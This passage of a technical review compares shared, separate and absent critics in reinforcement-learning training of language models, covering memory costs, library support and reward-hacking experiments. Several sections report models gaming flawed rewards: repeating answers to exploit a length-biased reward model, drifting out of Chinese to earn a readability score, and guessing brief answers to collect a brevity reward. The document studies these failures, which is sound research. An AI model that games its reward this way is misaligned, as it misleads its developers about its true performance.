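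The experiments don't test the theorem. Training on the solver's result alone produced translations that changed the meaning of the problem in 35.7% of solved cases, compared with 6.4% for the full method. This is evidence for adding the judge and editor, but not for sharing their parameters. On one planning domain, three separate models solved 0% of problems and the shared model solved 71%, so the separate version had no successes to check for cheating. Zero scores on this domain should also be treated with caution, because the paper's tables report both 13% faithful success and 0% success without the judge.

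### Repetition on StackExchange

The most suggestive observation about sharing and hacking comes from Santacroce and colleagues' experiments on data from StackExchange, where users vote on answers to questions. The most popular answers were longer on average, which the researchers found led to "trivial reward models". During PPO, policies often learned to repeat their answers, which would be an easy way to get a high score from a reward model that favors length.

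| Method | Critic | Starting model and reward model | Repeated its answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | Separate network with its own adapter | Trained separately | Yes |
| J-Hydra-PPO | Same adapter as the policy | One model with two heads | Yes |
| Hydra-PPO | Own adapter on the same frozen trunk | One model with two heads | No |

Repetition persisted in LoRA-PPO and J-Hydra-PPO over several attempts. Sharing was probably not the only cause, because LoRA-PPO has a separate critic. LoRA-PPO also differed from Hydra-PPO in its starting policy, reward model and trunk, any of which could explain its repetition.

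J-Hydra-PPO and Hydra-PPO are a closer comparison because they started from the same model, though they differed in adapter capacity and learning rates. J-Hydra-PPO also failed to raise its reward, so its repetition looks more like unstable training than successful reward hacking. Measuring reward and repetition throughout each run would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Combined rewards and critic-free methods

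Some reports of hacking concern GRPO specifically. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, studied training on the sum of several rewards. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, they prove that the correlation between reward $i$ and GRPO's advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the more variable reward. Their method, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding them up. Both correlations are then 0.71.

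In one experiment, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into Chinese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the share of outputs that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, because the readability score did not check the language. Training with MO-GRPO instead lowered the share to 5.6%. When the researchers kept GRPO but added a large penalty for other languages, the share fell to 1.2%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the translations to the original model's in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 33.2% without the penalty.

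The imbalance could also occur in training with a critic. The same correlation would hold for the first token's advantage in PPO at $\lambda = 1$, because subtracting a prompt's value from the summed reward does not change how much each reward varies, though Ichihara and colleagues did not run PPO. The correlation also holds for Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation and produced 70.7% non-Chinese outputs. In the English-to-Japanese experiment, scaling each reward by constants measured before training also prevented hacking.

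Their tests of group size suggest that stronger optimization can make hacking worse. On Japanese translation, using six answers per prompt instead of two raised GRPO's readability score from 0.77 to 0.87 but lowered accuracy from 0.67 to 0.64. Larger groups provide both a better baseline and more data per step, so the result doesn't show the effect of the baseline alone. Still, it is consistent with the concern that a more accurate critic could help a model exploit a flawed reward faster.

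Equalizing the rewards' variances does not help when one reward is much easier to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B one reward for solving a math problem and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. The model learned to guess a number in about nine tokens. The table shows how often at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Training | Solved within four attempts |
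|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 63.4% |
| GRPO on both rewards | 22.0% |
| Dr. GRPO on both rewards | 21.2% |
| MO-GRPO on both rewards | 21.7% |
| GRPO, brevity rewarded only in correct answers | 58.1% |

A simple model in the same paper helps explain why changing the baseline has little effect. The policy chooses between an easy action that always earns the brevity reward and is correct 10% of the time, and a hard action that is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The easy action earns an average reward of 1.1, and the hard one earns 1.01. Even the exact policy gradient, which has no sampling noise, eventually moves the policy to the easy action. PPO with a perfect critic at $\lambda = 1$ estimates the same gradient, so it should also move the policy to the easy action.

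The researchers did find one weakness caused by GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Suppose a developer lowers the weight of the brevity reward to 0.1, and only one of four wrong answers in a group is short. The rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of 1.73, the same as if it had earned 1, while Dr. GRPO gives it 0.075. On hard problems, GRPO therefore cancels the low weight meant to keep brevity unimportant. A critic-based method that normalizes advantages over the whole batch would largely preserve the difference in scale. The researchers tested Dr. GRPO only with equal weights, so the practical effect is unknown.

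### Different algorithms against the same reward model

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained four models on helpful dialogue with PPO, A2C and GRPO. A2C (advantage actor-critic) is an older method with a critic and, in this version, no clipping. Both PPO and A2C used a separate critic initialized from the reward model. GPT-5-nano compared the policies' answers with those of the supervised model. In the table, "hacking" means the reward rose without a matching gain in win rate, and "collapse" means both fell sharply.

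| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Hacking | Hacking, then collapse | Mild hacking late |
| Gemma2-9B | Hacking, then collapse | Hacking, then collapse | Mild hacking late |
| Llama3.1-8B | Hacking, then collapse | Neither | Sustained hacking |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Neither | Neither | Neither |

Reward hacking occurred with and without a critic, but only the critic-based methods collapsed. Since the measured reward also falls in a collapse, reward hacking alone can't explain it. Fu and colleagues suggest that very large rewards make the critic's training unstable and produce extreme advantages. Their remedy compares each answer's reward with that of a reference answer and maps the difference to a value between 0 and 1. This prevented the collapses in PPO and A2C and had a smaller effect in GRPO, which fits their explanation. But bounding the reward also limits how much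 the policy gains from extreme scores, so the remedy may have worked partly by reducing hacking.

Differences in training settings make most of the comparisons unfair. On Llama, GRPO's learning rate was ten times PPO's and twenty times A2C's, which could explain why GRPO hacked the reward persistently while A2C did not. On Gemma2-2B, GRPO trained on only about 8,600 prompts, while PPO began hacking the reward after roughly 10,000.

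The Gemma2-9B runs give the closest comparison of PPO and GRPO because both used the same policy learning rate and number of prompts. PPO's win rate fell to zero, while GRPO's declined only slightly near the end. This is some evidence that a separate critic can add another way for training to fail. The paper's critic settings include $\lambda = 0.95$, so bootstrapping from a bad critic is a plausible cause, which a run at $\lambda = 1$ could test. The study did not include RLOO or REINFORCE++, so it does not show whether other critic-free methods behave like GRPO.

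### An experiment that could isolate sharing

No published experiment seems to directly compare shared and separate critics on reward hacking. A suitable test would use math problems with known answers but take the reward from a language-model judge that the policy can exploit. The known answers would serve only to measure hacking.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures when hacking begins. Every 10 steps of GRPO training, the policy answered 100 evaluation problems twice, and the researchers measured the share of answers that were wrong, used a particular trick, and were accepted by the judge. They dated the start of hacking to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which this share was at least 5 percentage points above its starting level. Most runs began from policies seeded with the tricks. In a run without seeding, only 5 of 76,800 answers used a trick, and hacking never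 began. A comparison of shared and separate critics would also need seeded policies, because otherwise chance discoveries could decide the result.

The experiment would need at least five versions, all starting from the same policy weights. The critics would also need the same starting trunk and the same scaling of value targets.

| Version | Source of the advantages | Value loss trains the policy's trunk |
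|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | Separate network | No |
| Separate critic plus an extra value head on the policy | Separate network | Yes |
| Shared critic | Value head on the policy | Yes |
| Detached value head | Value head on the policy | No |
| RLOO | Rewards of other answers | No |

Comparing the separate critic with and without the extra value head on the policy tests sharing most directly, because the advantages come from the same kind of critic in both. If hacking differs between them, the likely cause is the value loss's effect on the policy's trunk. Running each version at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.95 would show how much bootstrapping contributes. Scoring continuations with the judge would show whether the critic overestimates the reward or correctly predicts a reward that is itself wrong.

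The researchers should compare true accuracy at equal levels of measured reward, as well as the step at which hacking begins. Interference could slow all learning, in which case a shared critic would delay hacking without making the policy less prone to it. Sharing could also speed up hacking. The value loss trains the trunk to represent whatever predicts the judge's score, including the features of wrong answers that the judge scores highly, and the policy could then use those features to produce more such answers.

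## What training runs and software use, and what each design costs

A separate critic can double the memory that training needs, while a value head on the policy adds almost none. Memory use and the available code have influenced which design people choose, as have experimental results.

### Memory arithmetic for a 7-billion-parameter model

In a common setup, each trained parameter takes 16 bytes of memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for Adam's two running averages. A policy with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB before it processes any text. A frozen model of the same size needs only its weights, which take 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter.

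The table shows what each addition costs, using the layer sizes of Llama 7B where they matter.

| Addition to the policy | Extra memory |
|---|---|
| Separate critic, 7 billion parameters | 112 GB |
| Separate critic, 1.7 billion parameters | 27 GB |
| Rank-128 adapter for the critic on a shared frozen trunk | 5 GB |
| Value head on the policy's trunk | Under 0.1 MB |
| Frozen reference model for a KL penalty | 14 GB |
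| Frozen reward model | 14 GB |
| Seven more answers of 1,000 tokens, generated at the same time | 4 GB, during generation only |

With verifiable rewards and no KL penalty, a full-size critic raises total memory from 112 to 224 GB, which matches Hou and colleagues' remark that a critic essentially doubles the memory footprint. In RLHF with both frozen models, it raises the total from 140 to 252 GB. These figures exclude the intermediate results that training stores for the backward pass, which grow with the length and number of answers.

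Generating a group of eight answers adds no trained parameters but needs a larger cache, because a transformer stores data about every earlier token as it generates text. The cache takes about 0.5 MB per token for Llama 7B and much less for many newer models. The 112 GB needed for a separate critic could hold the Llama 7B caches of about 210 answers of 1,000 tokens each.

The main drawback of sampling a group of answers to each prompt is the extra computation. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes six. A separate critic of the same size adds two for predicting the value and six for its own training, so each answer requires 16 operations per parameter and token with a critic and 8 without. Eight critic-free answers to a prompt require 64, four times as much as one answer with a critic. But if both methods train on the same total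 number of answers, the critic-free run needs half the computation. The difference in running time is smaller, because generation produces one token at a time and uses the processors less efficiently than training does.

### Measured memory and running time

Santacroce and colleagues measured three versions of PPO with adapters, using Llama 7B and 800-token texts on eight 80 GB GPUs. The memory figures are per GPU.

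| Method | Batch size per GPU | Memory for models | Total memory | Inference per sample | Update per sample | Total time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 GB | 68.0 GB | 17.23 s | 1.52 s | 18.75 s |
| J-Hydra-PPO | 4 | 14.3 GB | 67.9 GB | 4.63 s | 0.38 s | 5.01 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 4 | 15.9 GB | 71.1 GB | 4.88 s | 1.59 s | 6.47 s |

LoRA-PPO keeps four 7-billion-parameter models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. Hydra-PPO keeps one and switches adapters, turning them off when it needs the reference or reward model. Part of its memory saving comes from merging the frozen models with the trained ones. Making only that change to LoRA-PPO saved about 20% of the memory.

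Hydra-PPO took 65% less time per sample than LoRA-PPO, but the two methods used different batch sizes. Hydra-PPO saved enough memory to process four samples at a time instead of one, which makes inference more efficient. The entire speedup came from inference, since the update took no less time per sample. A program that already generates answers in large batches on other GPUs might gain much less.

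Comparing J-Hydra-PPO with Hydra-PPO comes closer to isolating the memory and time that a second adapter adds, because both use one trunk and the same batch size. Joining the adapters, as J-Hydra-PPO does, saved only 3.2 GB of memory, about 5%, and 23% of the time. The time saving disappeared at a length of 1,024 tokens. J-Hydra-PPO also produced worse answers on most datasets.

Full PPO without adapters did not fit on the GPUs. Santacroce and colleagues scaled up measurements from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to estimate that full PPO would need about 220 GB per GPU.

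Liang and colleagues measured how much memory a shared critic saves when the whole network trains. Across two tasks and two model sizes, SAPO's peak memory was 15.2% to 35.6% lower than PPO's with a separate critic. The largest drop, from 139.1 to 89.6 GB, was with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop. By the arithmetic above, a critic of that size accounts for about 25 of the 49.5 GB saved. The rest may have come from the critic's intermediate results.

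On ALFWorld, each SAPO iteration took 22.6% less time than a PPO iteration with the smaller model and 23.6% less with the 7-billion-parameter model. This means that PPO iterations, with their separate critic, took 29% to 31% longer. S3AC's critic slowed training by a similar amount. SAPO's savings are a better argument for sharing than J-Hydra-PPO's because SAPO's success rates were similar to PPO's.

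### From shared critics to separate ones

OpenAI's 2019 project on human preferences used a language model with 774 million parameters. Ziegler and colleagues trained it with the PPO2 code from OpenAI's Baselines library and kept most of the default settings. In its summarization project a year later, OpenAI described the 2019 design as a shared network and switched to separate ones. At 16 bytes per parameter, a separate critic would have taken 12 GB of memory in the first project, while it took about 107 GB for the largest model in the second. OpenAI gave up sharing just as a separate critic needed much more memory, so memory can't have been the reason.

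InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, also had a separate critic that started from the reward model. The critic had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion, so it added about 3% to the memory for trained parameters. Tülu 3, an open training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, started its value model from a reward model even though a program checked the answers in its final RL stage. In early 2025 the institute retrained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with GRPO instead of PPO.

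Many other open projects chose GRPO after DeepSeek-R1 appeared in January 2025. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026), a system that answers questions about long documents, links GRPO's growing popularity to models like DeepSeek-R1 and cites its savings in computation and memory. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies RL to mobile networks, calls GRPO the de facto choice for training reasoning models.

Memory matters most to people with little hardware. The policy's 112 GB alone doesn't fit on one 40 or 80 GB GPU without adapters or other ways to save memory. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few such GPUs, has chapters on GRPO and several of its variants, but no chapter title mentions PPO or a critic.

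### Critics for long agent tasks

In 2026 some developers of coding agents went back to critics. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO for GLM-5.2. The model's tasks ran so long that the team split each attempt into pieces, which made it hard to average over several attempts. Hou and colleagues report that this training included SAO, their method that uses a critic and one attempt per prompt. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion parameters, so a fully trained critic of the same size would need about 12,000 GB of memory. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai used SAO again for GLM-5.3, with more varied tasks.

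Z.ai adopted SAO's token filter before its critic. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier model, already describes the filter. Most of SAO's lead over ordinary GRPO came from this filter, so GLM-5.2's success cannot be attributed to the critic alone.

*KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives three reasons for training a coding agent with PPO instead of GRPO. One is the same problem with split attempts. When a program summarizes a long history or hands work to a second agent, a single attempt becomes several training samples that start from different texts. The program could give every sample the whole attempt's advantage, but attempts split into more samples would then count more. A critic can instead estimate the value of each sample from its own starting text.

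The second reason is that a critic can assign credit to individual turns, so training can penalize one bad tool call without penalizing the whole attempt. The third is that a critic can use information hidden from the policy, such as test results, later turns and even the final reward. Using the final reward is risky because a critic given it can learn to predict it exactly at every token, which would make every advantage zero. Feedback on the answer in progress can also bias the gradient, as in Venkatraman and colleagues' analysis. The training reward rose steadily, so the critic evidently didn't cancel the whole signal, but the description of the method includes no safeguard against this and no comparison with an ordinary critic or GRPO.

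Other developers still train long-running agents without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project, reports stable training for 1,450 updates on a 30-billion-parameter model, even when the answers came from a policy eight updates old. The method was less stable in Shen and colleagues' tests, perhaps partly because developers tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones.

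### What the main libraries provide

TRL, Hugging Face's training library, has offered both kinds of critic. Its older PPO trainer put a value head on the policy, and the value loss also trained the policy layers below it. With LoRA, this means the policy and critic share one adapter, as in J-Hydra-PPO. People who followed the library's examples therefore trained a shared critic, even if they had not compared it with a separate one.

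Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation says that the current TRL trainer takes a separate value model. In its benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter policy trained this way had a 64.7% win rate on summaries, compared with 33.0% before RL. The benchmark does not include the older design. TRL now keeps PPO in its experimental section.

The trainer takes a single optimizer, and its example commands set one learning rate, although developers often give a separate critic its own. The built-in adapter option applies only to the policy. Someone who uses it to save memory when training a 7-billion-parameter policy would still need 112 GB for a critic of the same size, unless they add an adapter to the critic themselves.

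Developers often use verl and OpenRLHF for larger runs on many GPUs. In PPO, both libraries load the critic as a separate model with its own learning rate. They also offer critic-free methods such as GRPO and RLOO. According to the GLM team's GitHub page, *GLM 5*, Z.ai trains with its own library, slime. The team also recommends ms-swift, which supports PPO and GRPO.

With these libraries, changing from PPO to GRPO mostly means changing settings, but sharing a trunk can require new code. Santacroce and colleagues, for example, modified DeepSpeed-Chat to build Hydra-PPO. The extra programming gives developers a reason to avoid shared critics, even if those critics would work well.

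### What practice can and cannot show

The published runs show that large language models can improve with a separate critic or with none, but they provide much less evidence about shared critics. Among the large models and open recipes described here, only OpenAI's 2019 project used a fully shared critic. Developers may have avoided sharing because it performed badly, because their library didn't offer it, or because GRPO saves the same memory without adding a value loss to the policy's training.

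The public record is also incomplete, because the leading closed laboratories publish few details of their RL algorithms. One of them could have found that sharing works well at large scale, or that it fails, without outsiders knowing.

Even detailed reports rarely isolate the effect of the critic, because teams change many things between models. The KAT-Coder team first blamed slow progress and crashes on its RL algorithm and worked hard at tuning settings and trying variants. It then found that about 16% of early attempts contained a test environment failure, such as a wrong test result or an empty response. After repairs brought the error rate below 2%, training collapsed about a tenth as often. If the team had switched to a critic during the repairs, it could easily have credited the critic with the improvement.
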